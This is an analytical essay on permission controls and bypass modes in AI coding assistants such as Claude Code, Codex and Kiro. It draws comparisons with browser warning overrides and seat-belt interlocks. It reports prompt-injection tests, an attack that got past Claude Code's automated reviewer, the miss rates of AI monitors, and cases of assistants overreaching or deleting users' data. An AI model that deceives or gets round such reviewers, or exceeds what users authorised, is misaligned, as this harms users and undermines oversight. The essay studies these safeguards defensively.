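In a controlled test, researchers decide how many attempts to make, so they can calculate the share that succeed. Anthropic commissioned a company called Trajectory Labs to run such a test of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions for the assistant in material it reads. Trajectory Labs prepared 72 scenarios without showing them to Anthropic and ran each one ten times, for a total of 720 attempts. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm outside the test, such as fraud or the theft of sensitive data.

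| Assistant | Attacks that succeeded with the automated reviewer on | Attacks that succeeded with checks off |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 | 0% | 0.09% on average |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.83% | 19.03% |

For Codex, turning off the checks more than tripled the number of successful attacks, from 42 out of 720 to 137. For Claude Code, it made almost no difference, because the models themselves resisted nearly every attack. The model mattered more than the mode in this test. More of the attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with its reviewer on than against Anthropic's models with no reviewer.

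The test compared bypass modes with automated reviewers but not with manual approval, so it doesn't measure how much protection a developer loses when she stops answering prompts. It also used a browser connection built by Trajectory Labs, without the protections in either company's own browser extension. OpenAI released a new version of its reviewer shortly before Anthropic published the results, and that version might have scored differently.

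Zero successes in 720 attempts is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 0.4%, even if the attempts were independent, and ten runs of the same scenario are not fully independent. Real attackers can also keep adjusting an attack until it works. Willison wanted more independent confirmation before believing that Anthropic had solved the problem. Less than three weeks later, he reported that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found an attack on Claude Code's automated reviewer that worked 80% of the time.

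## Does an easy off switch lead more people to use it?

The harm from an off switch depends on how many people use it and how much protection each of them loses. The main objection to an easy switch is that it will attract people who would never have evaded the control. Web browsers offer the best test, because their makers have changed how easy it is to override a warning and measured how users responded. American cars of the mid-1970s are the opposite case, with a control that had almost no official way around it.

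### Two browsers, one warning

When a browser connects to a site over HTTPS, which encrypts the connection, the site presents a digital certificate to prove its identity. If the browser can't verify the certificate, it shows a full-page warning because an attacker may be intercepting the connection. The user can usually override the warning and continue to the site.

*Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) recorded how Chrome and Firefox users responded to more than 25 million security warnings. Chrome users overrode 70.2% of certificate warnings and Firefox users 33.0%. The users were browsing normally and had agreed to share usage data, so laboratory conditions did not distort the results. The Firefox figure is less reliable because it comes from about 11,000 warnings seen by people testing pre-release versions, compared with 16.7 million for Chrome.

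The number of clicks may not explain why Chrome users overrode more warnings. Chrome's warning took one click to override and Firefox's took three. But for warnings about sites that spread malicious software (malware) or steal passwords (phishing), Firefox required one click and Chrome two. Chrome users still overrode 23.2% of malware warnings, compared with 7.2% for Firefox users, and 18.0% of phishing warnings, compared with 9.1%.

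Part of the gap in override rates for certificate warnings came from how the browsers stored decisions. Firefox saved an override permanently by default, while Chrome showed the warning again on later visits. Akhawe and Felt imagine a user who turns back from one faulty site but visits another nine times. The same behavior produces an override rate of 50% in Firefox, where she overrides one warning out of two, and 90% in Chrome, where she overrides nine out of ten.

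Technically skilled people may also be more likely to override warnings. Linux users clicked through 34.8% of Firefox's phishing warnings, compared with 8.9% for Windows users, although Linux gives no extra protection against phishing. Akhawe and Felt suggest that technical skill may make people less cautious, though the pattern did not hold for every warning. If they are right, software developers might use an easy off switch more than the general public.

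### Hiding the override

For *Experimenting At Scale With Google Chrome's SSL Warning*, Felt, Almuhimedi and colleagues showed a random sample of Chrome users a copy of Firefox's warning page in August 2013. These users overrode 56.1% of warnings, compared with 67.9% for Chrome's usual page. The researchers estimated that the page's design and Firefox's final pop-up dialog together explained between a third and a half of the difference in override rates between the browsers.

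The copied page required two clicks, but 98% of the people who made the first also made the second, so the extra click can't have had much effect. Firefox's own third step, a pop-up with technical details, stopped about 15% of those who reached it. Most people seem to decide when they first see the warning, and a simple confirmation afterwards rarely changes their minds. The dialog that Claude Code shows when somebody first starts bypass mode probably stops few people too, because they already decided when they typed the flag.

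Google then redesigned the warning page. The old warning gave the safe and unsafe choices equal prominence. The new one had a bright blue button for going back, and users had to click a grey link labelled "Advanced" to see the link to the site. Felt, Ainslie and colleagues tested the new wording and layout in a randomised experiment in 2014, reported in *Improving SSL Warnings*. With the old layout, the new wording reduced the override rate only from 69.1% to 67.9%. Adding the new layout reduced it to 41.7%.

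People didn't need to understand the danger to act on the new design. In a separate survey, the researchers showed people the new text and asked which of two things might happen if they ignored it. Just under half chose correctly, about as many as would by guessing.

When Google released the new page to all Chrome users, the share of warnings that users overrode fell from 63% to 38%, and it was still 39% several months later. This is the best evidence for the objection to easy switches. For about a quarter of all warnings, users would continue to the site if the option was visible but turn back if it was hidden behind one click. The redesign also made going back look like the recommended choice, so we can't attribute the whole drop to the extra click.

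Some of those users may have reached the site another way. A person who gives up on Chrome and opens the site in another browser counts as having heeded Chrome's warning, and Felt and colleagues could not directly measure how often this happened. In an earlier laboratory study, some participants asked to switch browsers because Firefox's warning was too complicated to get past. Google checked its help pages for complaints from Chrome users who couldn't find the link and saw none, but this is only mildly reassuring because users who had reached the site another way had little reason to complain.

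### False alarms and saved decisions

Many certificate warnings come from badly configured servers, and the browser usually can't tell these from an attack. Weinberger and Felt (*A Week to Remember*) believe that false alarms are much more common than real attacks, although nobody knows the actual rate.

Repeated false alarms teach people to ignore a warning. Chrome's most common certificate error (56% of the total) was also the one users overrode most often (81.8%) and fastest. They overrode only 57.4% of warnings about expired certificates. Akhawe and Felt see this as a sign of warning fatigue, but note that an expired certificate may also surprise people because the site used to work. Other researchers, cited by Weinberger and Felt, measured people's brain activity as the same security dialog kept appearing. Visual processing dropped after one exposure and had fallen a great deal after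 thirteen.

A browser can reduce repeated warnings by saving the user's decision to override them. Weinberger and Felt randomly assigned Chrome users to six versions, which saved an override either until the browser restarted or for a fixed period, from one day to three months. They measured "regret", which is how often users who had overridden a warning turned back when they saw it again after the saved decision expired.

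| Override saved for | Warnings overridden | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Until restart | 43.7% | 16.0% |
| One day | 37.0% | 15.7% |
| Three days | 33.2% | 17.4% |
| One week | 30.1% | 20.6% |
| One month | 25.6% | 25.6% |
| Three months | 24.7% | 25.9% |

People heed a much larger share of warnings when their decisions are saved for longer, but the increase could be mostly arithmetic. Suppose that under the original policy users see 100 warnings, heed 56 and override 44. If the only effect of saving decisions for three months is to remove 25 repeat overrides, users see 75 warnings and still heed 56, which is 75%. That is almost exactly the rate in the experiment, even though nobody in this example has become safer. Weinberger and Felt hoped that fewer false alarms would make people take the remaining warnings more seriously, but these percentages can't show whether that happened.

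The increase in regret is easier to interpret, because people sometimes change their minds, and the longer the browser stores an override, the longer they go without a protection they might now want. Regret is an imperfect measure, since someone may turn back the second time only because of a distraction. Google accepted an increase of up to five percentage points and chose to store overrides for one week. After Chrome adopted this policy in September 2015, users overrode 28.2% of warnings and the regret rate was 18.2%.

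The number of times people use an off switch is a poor measure of how much protection they lose. People will use a switch that resets every day many more times than one that stays off, even if they spend less time unprotected.

### Sites with no override

For some sites, browsers normally don't let users bypass certificate warnings. Any site can request this by sending browsers an instruction, known as HSTS, to load it only over a valid secure connection. Chrome also came with a built-in list of protected sites, which in 2013 included Google, PayPal and Twitter. At that time, users could not bypass 20% of Chrome's certificate warnings, compared with 1% of Firefox's.

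A firm block is reasonable here. An attack on a site that holds money or private messages can do a lot of damage. The owners of these sites are also less likely to let a certificate lapse, so the block seldom stops anyone without good cause. The site's owner, not the user, decides whether to use the block.

The two browsers' rates are also hard to compare directly. Chrome's 70.2% covers only warnings that users could override. Firefox let users override warnings on many of the important sites where Chrome did not, and users may have been more careful on those sites. Akhawe and Felt calculate that this could account for up to 15 percentage points of the 37-point gap between the browsers.

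Blocking every override is a much blunter policy. When Weinberger and Felt tested browsers in February 2016, UC Mini for Android allowed no certificate overrides, so its users could not reach even a harmless site with a configuration mistake. Their obvious solution was to open a different browser. Neither study measured how many people switched browsers after an absolute block, and an employer would want that figure before removing an off switch altogether.

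### What people do with a default

In 2013, Firefox's last dialog had a pre-ticked box for storing the override permanently. Users unticked it 21.3% of the time.

Few people seem to want permanent overrides when asked. Weinberger and Felt surveyed Australians and Americans about how long they wanted Chrome to remember an override. Only 8% of the Australians and 18% of the Americans chose "forever", and just over half of each group wanted it to apply once, while they were using the site. These were different people answering about a different browser, so the gap between 79% and 18% doesn't measure the default's effect. It does suggest that many Firefox users had accepted a lasting loss of protection because the box was already ticked.

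Google's Chrome browser now warns all users by default before they open a site without HTTPS, according to DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues in *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* (2026). The warning had been an optional setting since 2022. Without it, Chrome just labelled such sites "Not Secure" in the address bar, which users could easily miss and which appeared only after the risky connection had begun.

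Google waited until the warning would be rare. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which the median user saw less than one warning a week and 95% of users saw fewer than three. Google achieved this partly by leaving out private addresses, such as a home router's settings page, where HTTPS is hard to set up and attacks are less likely. Chrome also doesn't repeat the warning for an insecure site that the user visits regularly.

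Users can still turn the setting off. The share who do so will show how many people use an open switch when a control is on by default and rarely interrupts them. This test will favor supporters of easy switches, since few office controls interrupt people less than once a week.

### The car that wouldn't start

In August 1973, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency, began requiring an interlock in new cars without airbags or other automatic restraints. The engine would not start until the driver and any front-seat passenger had fastened their seat belts. Cars from the two previous years had only a warning light and a buzzer, and many drivers had silenced the buzzer by leaving the belt buckled behind the seat or tying a knot in it. The interlock therefore checked that people sat down before buckling up.

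The Day's *Seat belt interlocks can increase restraint use, IIHS finds* mentions a bypass button for starting the car in certain cases, but a driver who disliked belts had to find another way to avoid them on every trip, and many did. *Safety Belt Interlock System* (Westefeld and Phillips, 1975), a survey for NHTSA, drew on 2,226 telephone interviews with people who owned or drove 1974 cars. Of these, 33% said the interlock on their car no longer worked because someone had disabled it, most commonly by unplugging the sensor that detected a person in the seat. Another 13% left the interlock working but got round it on some trips by buckling the belt behind their back, hooking it to the door handle or starting the engine without sitting on the seat.

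Many of these drivers disliked seat belts themselves, saying they were uncomfortable, inconvenient, or unnecessary on short trips. But the interlock also produced false alarms. Of the drivers, 19% had experienced a fault, most often that the car wouldn't start even with the belt fastened, and about half of them still hadn't had it repaired. A letter to new car owners in NHTSA's files includes the complaint that anyone who put a briefcase or a bowling ball on the front seat had to buckle it up before driving off.

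Roadside observers in 19 cities also recorded who was wearing a belt. In February 1974, 64% of drivers and front-seat passengers in 1974 cars wore both lap and shoulder belts. By November, the share had fallen to 41%. Westefeld and Phillips attribute the decline partly to faults that developed as the cars aged and partly to drivers learning from other people how to defeat the interlock.

Despite this evasion, people in cars with the interlock wore seat belts much more than people in slightly older cars. Westefeld and Phillips (1976), in *Safety Belt Interlock System Usage Survey*, found that by June 1975, 43% of front-seat occupants in 1974 cars were wearing at least a lap belt, compared with 20% in 1973 cars. The interlock doesn't explain all of this difference, because the 1974 cars also had a new one-piece belt and a buzzer that was harder to fool. Still, a strict control can protect more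 people than a mild one that drivers have little reason to evade, even if nearly half of drivers evade the strict one at least sometimes.

### How drivers got rid of the interlock

Drivers who resented the interlock pulled out plugs and wrote to Congress. Time's *SAFETY* reports that the volume and vehemence of their letters impressed House members, who voted 339 to 49 for an amendment to end the requirement. A law enacted on 27 October 1974 barred NHTSA from requiring an interlock, or a buzzer that sounded for more than eight seconds after the driver turned the key (U.S. Code, 2009).

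Drivers therefore lost the buzzer as well as the interlock, and got a light and a sound lasting four to eight seconds instead. The Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004) reports that in one test with rental cars, 13.1% of drivers with this reminder wore both belts, compared with 12.8% of drivers with no reminder. A later NHTSA survey, covered by Automotive Fleet, found that belt use across all cars was about 20%, down from 25% three years earlier.

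The episode is also a rough test of what happens when a covert workaround becomes acceptable. In early 1974, NHTSA (1974) said that dealers could not disconnect an interlock as part of a sale, although the wider ban it supported would have left car owners free to do so. After Congress acted, NHTSA told a senator that it had no regulations on disconnecting interlocks. In 1974 cars, the share of people wearing both belts fell by 23 percentage points in the nine months to November 1974, then by only six points, to 35%, in the next seven. The decline should have sped up if official disapproval had been holding many people back. The people most eager to disconnect the interlock had probably done it already. Disconnecting it still took more effort than pressing a button, so the episode is better evidence about the effect of permission than about the effect of ease.

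People also resist more demanding controls more strongly, even before they can try to defeat them. In an early NHTSA study described by the Transportation Research Board, people drove rental cars with different seat belt systems. Drivers with the more demanding systems liked them less and were more likely to say they would modify or disconnect such a system in their own car. Opinions had not changed much four decades later, when research covered by The Day found that more than 80% of people favoured stronger seat belt reminders but only 32% favoured an interlock on the ignition.

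Supporters of open switches could reasonably say that a good off switch might have saved the interlock. Letting drivers occasionally override it for a bowling ball or a faulty sensor would have removed some of the most justified complaints. It would have done less for drivers who objected to being forced to wear a belt, and Westefeld and Phillips identify that resentment as a reason for the letters to Congress.

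### Working out the break-even

The browser redesign shows that an easier option attracts more users, and the interlock shows that a control without one can attract a lot of evasion. Whether a switch reduces harm overall depends on the balance between these effects. The calculation of newcomers per convert can be restated using shares of all users, which are easier to measure:

- c0 is the share who evade the control covertly when there is no easy switch.
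- c1 is the share who still evade it covertly when there is one.
- d is the share who then switch it off openly.
- Hc and Ho are the average extra harm per covert and per open case, the earlier H and D.

Without the switch, the extra harm per user is c0 × Hc. With it, the extra harm is c1 × Hc + d × Ho. The switch therefore reduces harm if

d × Ho < (c0 − c1) × Hc

or, dividing both sides, if Hc / Ho is greater than d / (c0 − c1).

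Suppose 20 of a company's 100 developers secretly evade a control. After the company adds an easy off switch, five still evade it secretly and 30 turn it off openly. Of those 30, 15 used to evade the control secretly and 15 used to leave it on. Because 15 fewer developers evade the control secretly but 30 now turn it off openly, the switch reduces harm only if secret evasion is more than twice as harmful as turning the control off openly.

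The result is sensitive to how many people use the switch. The next table varies d and keeps the other two shares at 20% and 5%.

| Switch off openly (d) | Of whom newcomers | Covert evasion must be more harmful by a factor of more than |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0% | 1 |
| 20% | 5% | 1.3 |
| 30% | 15% | 2 |
| 45% | 30% | 3 |
| 60% | 45% | 4 |

The factor can't fall below 1 unless some evaders respond to the switch by going back to using the control.

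Chrome's redesign changed the override rate by 25 percentage points, the same as the drop from 45% to 20% in the table. Making a switch hard to find may therefore reduce its use, but it may also leave more people evading in secret. If the share using the switch (d) falls to 20% and the share evading covertly (c1) rises from 5% to 10%, covert evasion again has to be more than twice as harmful as open use, as in the original example where 30% used the switch. An employer has to measure both shares to know whether hiding the switch has helped.

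The formula also assumes that the control stays in place. Drivers resented the interlock so much that Congress abolished it, and even people who had never evaded it lost its protection. If an employer expects a rigid control to provoke a similar backlash, that risk is a reason to include a switch.

### What has been measured?

The 1975 interlock survey measures c0 fairly directly. Drivers with a defeated interlock and drivers who got around a working one add up to 46%. That figure relies on what people told an interviewer, and some of them evaded the interlock on only a minority of trips. For machine guards, the only figures are safety professionals' estimates. Surveys of shadow AI come close to measuring c0, but most leave out employees who stopped using AI because of a ban.

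Browser makers have measured something like d very precisely, but their figures are per warning, and the bypass-mode figures for coding assistants are per session. Because neither is per person, neither can be used directly in the formula.

There is much less evidence for c1. To measure it, researchers would have to look for covert evasion where an easy switch already exists, and people may see little reason to look there. The nearest evidence is the broad allow rules that Claude Code users set, but these aren't necessarily secret. None of the browser, car or coding studies measured c0, c1 and d for the same group of people.

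We can sometimes estimate the answer without all the figures. After Chrome's redesign, users overrode about 25 fewer warnings in every 100. Suppose that in five of those 25 cases, the user opened the site in another browser instead. Each of those five visits would have to do five times as much harm as an ordinary override to cancel out the benefit. That is unlikely, because the other major browsers had certificate warnings too.

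The ratio of the two harms, Hc / Ho, is the hardest part to estimate. For seat belts it was probably close to 1 on any single trip, because a crash is just as dangerous for an unbelted driver whether she pulled out a plug or pressed a button. But a disconnected sensor stayed disconnected, so it caused more harm over time than a switch that reset after each trip would have. Women whose car had a disabled interlock usually said that a relative or somebody outside the family had disabled it, so one person's decision could remove the protection of everyone who used the car.

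With coding assistants, the ratio depends on the type of harm. A developer who moves to a private account with an automated reviewer may be less likely to delete a database than a colleague who uses the approved tool in bypass mode. But she also sends the company's code to a service her employer doesn't know about. The ratio could be below 1 for deleted files and far above 1 for leaked code, so an employer would have to do the calculation separately for each.

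## Can a less intrusive control remove the reason to switch it off?

Hiding an off switch and offering one both have drawbacks, and few employers have the data to tell which are greater. In 2026, three makers of coding assistants tried to avoid the choice by using a second model to check the assistant's actions, so that the user seldom has to answer a permission request. Anthropic released auto mode for Claude Code as a research preview on 24 March, presenting it as a safer alternative to skipping permissions. OpenAI added Auto-review to Codex in April, and Amazon added "Approve for me" to Kiro in November.

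Machine designers who follow ISO 14119 do something similar when they add a setup mode so that nobody needs to defeat the guard. This can work with coding assistants only if the reviewer catches enough to be worth keeping and the people who used to switch the checks off stop doing so.

### One command through auto mode

Suppose a developer asks Claude Code to "clean up old branches", the parallel versions of the code that she no longer needs. Some branches are only on her computer, and others are on a server she shares with colleagues. Claude Code lists the branches, picks out those that look old and prepares a command to delete them from the server. Anthropic adapted this example from its own incident log.

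Claude Code first applies fixed rules, according to Anthropic's documentation. A deny rule would block the deletion, and an ask rule would bring up a permission prompt. A narrow allow rule, such as one for running the project's tests, lets a command run without a prompt. If no rule applies, Claude Code allows actions that only read, so the assistant could list the branches without approval. It can also edit most project files without approval, because the developer can inspect and undo those changes later.

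A command to delete branches from a server goes to the automated reviewer. A fast filter first reads the developer's messages and the proposed command, then answers in one word whether to block it. The filter is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If its answer is to block, the model reviews the same material again, reasoning step by step about what the command would do and whether the developer authorised it. The reviewer blocks this deletion because it is irreversible and the developer may have meant only the branches on her own computer.

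The assistant receives a reason, usually the name of the rule, and an instruction to find a safer way. For example, it could delete the local branches and ask about the rest. The developer gets a notification and can approve a retry of the blocked action, or say in the chat exactly which branches it may delete. After repeated blocks, Claude Code goes back to asking her. If a fault prevents the reviewer from giving a verdict, the action doesn't run.

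The reviewer doesn't see the assistant's explanations or the output of earlier commands. Anthropic withheld the explanations to keep the assistant from talking the reviewer into a bad decision. When Anthropic included both, the reviewer was worse at catching overreach. A version that saw only the commands missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

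### The price of fewer interruptions

A reviewer's false positive rate is the share of harmless actions it blocks, and its false negative rate is the share of dangerous actions it lets through. In March, Anthropic measured the false positive rate on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions. It measured the false negative rate on 52 real actions in which the assistant had gone beyond what the user wanted, and on 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data.

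| | Harmless actions blocked | Overreaching actions missed | Data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Filter and second look | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second look reduces false alarms from about 850 to about 40 in every 10,000 harmless actions, but it also clears some dangerous actions that the filter had caught. Anthropic accepted this loss of protection to make the control less intrusive.

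That can still reduce harm overall. Suppose every user's assistant overreaches equally often, and bypass mode stops none of it. More overreaching actions would get through with the filter alone than with the full reviewer if the filter's extra false alarms drove more than about 11% of users into bypass mode. Nobody has measured how many would switch, but 11% seems plausible given that a quarter of interactive sessions were starting in bypass mode by that summer.

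Most of the reviewer's blocks may still be false alarms. If ten of every 10,000 actions were dangerous, it would block about eight of them along with 40 harmless ones. People who saw that many false alarms in a browser would learn to ignore the warning. But in auto mode, the assistant responds to most blocks by trying another approach, so false alarms take little of the user's attention.

The 17% miss rate is uncertain because it comes from about nine misses in 52 actions, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The sample also leaves out overreach that nobody noticed, because the 52 actions were ones that an employee had refused or somebody had flagged afterwards. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions but found no version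 whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

Anthropic calls the reviewer a substantial improvement for someone who used to run Claude Code in bypass mode, but "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reads every request. Whether a workplace is safer with the reviewer therefore depends on how many of its developers are careful readers. Suppose careful readers catch every dangerous command and the rest do as badly as the testers in Anthropic's experiment, who refused 13.6%. The reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands, so manual approval would stop more of them only if more than 87% of developers were careful readers. In the Chalmers-led survey, fewer than half even said they read requests carefully. A typical team is therefore probably safer with the reviewer, although its most careful members may be less safe.

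### Codex and Kiro

OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes the feature as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". An automatic reviewer answers Codex's requests to act outside its sandbox, which would otherwise go to the user. Inside the sandbox, Codex can edit the project's files and run commands without review, but it normally can't reach the network.

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with a snapshot of use inside OpenAI. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox. Under manual approval, each of the other 720 would have interrupted the user. The reviewer approved 713 and denied seven. After the denials, the assistant found a safer way to continue in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three. The user was therefore interrupted three times instead of 720, though the ratio depends on the work and on how the sandbox is set up.

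Giri and Raina explain that Kiro applies the user's own rules first and sends any action the rules don't cover to a reviewer model, which runs the action, blocks it, or refers it to the user when the model is uncertain. During a week of use inside Amazon, the rules settled around 70% of actions. The model reviewed the other 30%, referring about 2% of those to the user and blocking under 1%.

These figures imply that the reviewer prompted the user on about six in every 1,000 actions. Before the change, Kiro prompted users on about 158 in every 1,000. The comparison is rough, because the two samples cover different users and the lower figure leaves out prompts that come from people's own "always ask" rules, but it suggests a large reduction.

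| | Claude Code | Codex | Kiro |
|---|---|---|---|
| What goes to the reviewer | Actions no rule settles, except reading and most edits in the project | Requests to cross the sandbox boundary | Actions no rule covers |
| If the reviewer objects | The assistant gets the reason and looks for another way | The assistant gets the reason and looks for another way | Kiro blocks the action, or asks the user if the reviewer is unsure |
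| After repeated blocks | Asks the user, after three in a row or 20 in a session | Stops the assistant's turn, after three in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews | Asks the user, after three steps in a row |

Kiro's approach has an advantage when an action is clearly dangerous but it's unclear whether the user consented to it, because only the user knows what she meant. Anthropic's reviewer made most of its mistakes in these cases. But the user still has to read the question, and in Yan's experiment people who saw fewer prompts were no more likely to refuse the bad ones.

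### Error rates depend on the test

Trębacz and colleagues tested OpenAI's reviewer, mostly on synthetic cases, and it denied 90.3% of the actions in which the assistant overreached. In tests of prompt injection, it denied 99.3% of attempts to run outside code, steal secrets or upload data. That rate fell to 90.2% when they also counted deletions and tampering, although they thought most of the additional misses weren't serious.

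They also report that the reviewer approved 99.1% of requests that users had approved, so it seldom blocks requests that users would allow. The figure is weaker evidence of good judgement, because users approve dangerous requests too, and the reviewer may have repeated some of their mistakes.

The first independent test of Claude Code's reviewer produced much worse results. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope or the level of risk was not. The tasks led to 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode let through 81.0% of those it should have stopped. More than a third of the 253 actions belonged to categories that skip the reviewer. But even among the 160 it examined, the reviewer let through 70.3% of the dangerous actions and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones.

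| Reviewer and test | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, real overreach (March) | 17% | 0.4% |
| Claude Code, deliberately vague tasks (April) | 81.0% | 31.9% of those reviewed |
| Codex, synthetic overreach (April) | 9.7% | 0.9% |
| Claude Code, dangerous commands shown to testers (August) | 11% | – |
| Claude Code, synthetic attacks after improvements (August) | 7% | – |

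Ji and colleagues say their result reflects a different workload and doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%. That is fair, since they chose tasks that would be hard to judge. But people often give vague instructions at work, so their 81% is a reason not to apply Anthropic's figure to every kind of task. An employer whose staff manage servers with one-line requests should expect more misses than one whose staff mostly edit code.

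Anthropic has since given the reviewer more information about the project it protects. The last row of the table comes from Anthropic's work with Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, which inserted attacks into records of real coding sessions. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after the change. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. This suggests a real improvement, but it doesn't show whether the reviewer has become better at judging vague requests, because these were deliberate attacks.

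### Harm in real sessions

Tests can't show whether people are harmed less in daily use. The closest evidence is Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions, where serious, unrequested harm occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

The gap held at every severity level Anthropic tried, so it doesn't depend on where the company drew the line for "serious". It could still depend on which sessions the safety systems flagged. Suppose the two modes are equally safe and each produces 20 serious incidents in the same number of sessions. If the systems flag 317 manual sessions and 833 auto mode sessions, serious incidents make up 6.3% of flagged sessions in manual mode and 2.4% in auto mode. This could happen because the assistant works longer without stopping in auto mode, so it has more chances to do something minor that triggers a flag. To rule this out, Anthropic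 would have to publish the total number of sessions in each mode.

Some people also choose manual approval because the work is dangerous. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at the software company Gusto, told Anthropic that he switches out of auto mode and checks each step himself when a session touches production infrastructure. Anthropic recommends this for high-stakes changes. If many users follow that advice, manual sessions will include more of the work in which an assistant can do serious harm, and auto mode will look safer than it is. The comparison therefore somewhat supports Anthropic's claim that auto mode is at least as safe as ordinary manual approval, but it doesn't support the claim that auto mode cuts serious harm by more than half.

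### Who checks the reviewer?

Rehberger's attack on auto mode supports Willison's call for more independent tests, but its highest success rate, 80%, comes from only five attempts. According to *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, Rehberger tried three versions of the attack five times each, and they worked three, three and four times. These trials show that an attack can succeed, but not how often attacks succeed in general. They also don't refute Anthropic's result of no successes in 720 attempts, which didn't include this attack.

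Backslash Security thinks the AI reviewer is almost certainly better than a person who approves 93% of requests unread, but asks whether one AI model can be trusted to guard another. In Claude Code, both models normally come from Anthropic, so they could share a blind spot. Switching assistants doesn't necessarily help, because Kiro's reviewer also runs on an Anthropic model.

The makers answer that the two models have different jobs. Trębacz and colleagues argue that an assistant working to finish its task may treat an approval request as another obstacle, while the reviewer only has to decide whether one action should go ahead. Anthropic also helps keep these roles separate by withholding the assistant's explanations from the reviewer. Users can inspect the criteria, since OpenAI publishes its reviewer's policy and Claude Code can print its rules. This makes the maker's judgement easier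 to criticise and adjust, though few users are likely to read the rules, and reading them doesn't show how reliably the model applies them.

No maker promises that its reviewer will catch everything. Anthropic's documentation says auto mode "does not guarantee safety", and OpenAI says its own testers misled Auto-review into approving commands it should have refused. Trębacz and colleagues add that Auto-review isn't designed to stop a model that is strategically hiding its intentions. Employers who treat an automated approval as proof that an action was safe would repeat the mistake of treating a tired developer's click as human oversight.

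### Boundaries instead of questions

A sandbox reduces permission prompts without relying on a model's judgment. When auto mode came out, Willison (2026) said he trusted sandboxes "a whole lot more" because they restrict files and network connections deterministically. A sandbox applies the same limits every time, whatever the user seems to have meant.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that Claude Code's sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%. The assistant can read files and write inside the project, but has no network access by default. Since it can do little damage elsewhere, it rarely needs to ask for permission. Anthropic partly agrees with Willison, saying that protection based on a model will never be fully effective and so can't be the only safeguard.

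Sandboxes are more work for the user. Somebody has to configure each new capability, and a task that needs the network or the rest of the computer won't run until they do. A developer who keeps hitting the boundary has the same motive to remove it as one who keeps getting prompts has to turn them off. OpenAI tries to reduce this friction by letting the reviewer handle requests to cross the boundary. It also advises users to widen the sandbox slightly for common, safe tasks, so that fewer routine requests reach the reviewer. Claude Code users can combine a sandbox with auto mode, and Kiro offers a sandbox as an option.

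Stronger isolation can also make work less visible to the employer. Anthropic put Claude Cowork, its assistant for general office work, inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. Corporate security teams then found that their software couldn't monitor activity inside it. Administrators can retrieve logs afterwards, but Anthropic acknowledges that this isn't the same as live monitoring. Isolation also doesn't prevent every leak. In another case, data left Cowork through an address that the sandbox was supposed to allow, and Anthropic had to add another check.

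### Has bypass mode lost its appeal?

From 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions started in auto mode on several plans, including those for individuals and teams. Anthropic had also stopped charging these customers for the reviewer's extra use of the model. By late September, when *Claude Code Modes Compared* (Aleinikov, 2026) described version 2.1.283, auto mode had become the built-in default on the remaining plans too.

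Auto mode addresses one kind of nominal compliance by ignoring the broadest allow rules, so commands that used to run unchecked now go to the reviewer. The people who wrote those rules don't have to remember them or admit to writing them. Anthropic warns that its list of these broad rules will always be incomplete.

It does less to stop people from openly turning the control off. Bypass mode is still available, and developers still get it if they start Claude Code with the bypass flag or have saved the mode as a personal default. The developers most likely to move automatically are those who were answering prompts, carefully or not.

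Anthropic reported that 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode, but that figure dates from before the change. The company hasn't published a comparable figure since, so there is no direct evidence that bypass use has fallen.

Some users say they prefer the reviewer. Kunsman wanted the speed of bypass mode without the risk, and called auto mode "the better choice". Gusto adopted it partly because prompts were pushing engineers towards bypassing the checks. But Anthropic selected these customers, so their accounts don't show what users in general do. Anthropic staff told Willison that almost everyone at the company uses auto mode, which is encouraging but unsurprising, since Anthropic makes it.

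By April, sessions in Auto-review mode accounted for most of the text that Codex's desktop app processed for OpenAI employees, and Trębacz and colleagues say the share was growing. They don't say how many of those employees had previously used full access and how many had answered prompts. Long tasks also process more text than short ones, so most of the text could have come from a minority of employees.

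Some users outside the company stayed with full access. Auto-review had been available for more than two months when, in July, GPT-5.6 Sol deleted the data of people using full access. There were only a handful of reports, too few to show how common that choice was.

Developers can have several reasons to keep using bypass mode when a reviewer is available. Someone working in a disposable container may not need a reviewer. Reviews can also add a delay and, on some plans, a charge. Amazon bills Kiro users for reviews and leaves "Approve for me" off by default. A few people apparently want even fewer checks than bypass mode used to allow. In a version released after auto mode became the default, Anthropic let users remove the prompt that bypass mode still shows before the assistant deletes critical folders.

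Anthropic may already have the data to find out whether the reviewer leads people to stop using bypass mode. For several weeks after 14 August, sessions on individual and team plans started in auto mode by default, while those on enterprise plans did not. The company could compare how the share of developers using bypass mode changed in each group, leaving out isolated containers where it can identify them. A clear fall only on the plans with the new default would suggest that many people had switched off the checks to avoid the prompts. If the share barely moved in either group, it would be more likely that developers also wanted speed or complete control, which a quieter check doesn't give them.

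## How should an off switch be built?

Even with a good automated reviewer, some developers will keep using bypass mode, and every control sometimes blocks safe work. A maker who provides a switch for these cases has to decide what to call it, how much it turns off and for how long, and who finds out when someone uses it. Researchers have rarely tested these choices one at a time. The most useful evidence comes from software companies and hospitals that have for years let people override controls and kept records of the overrides.

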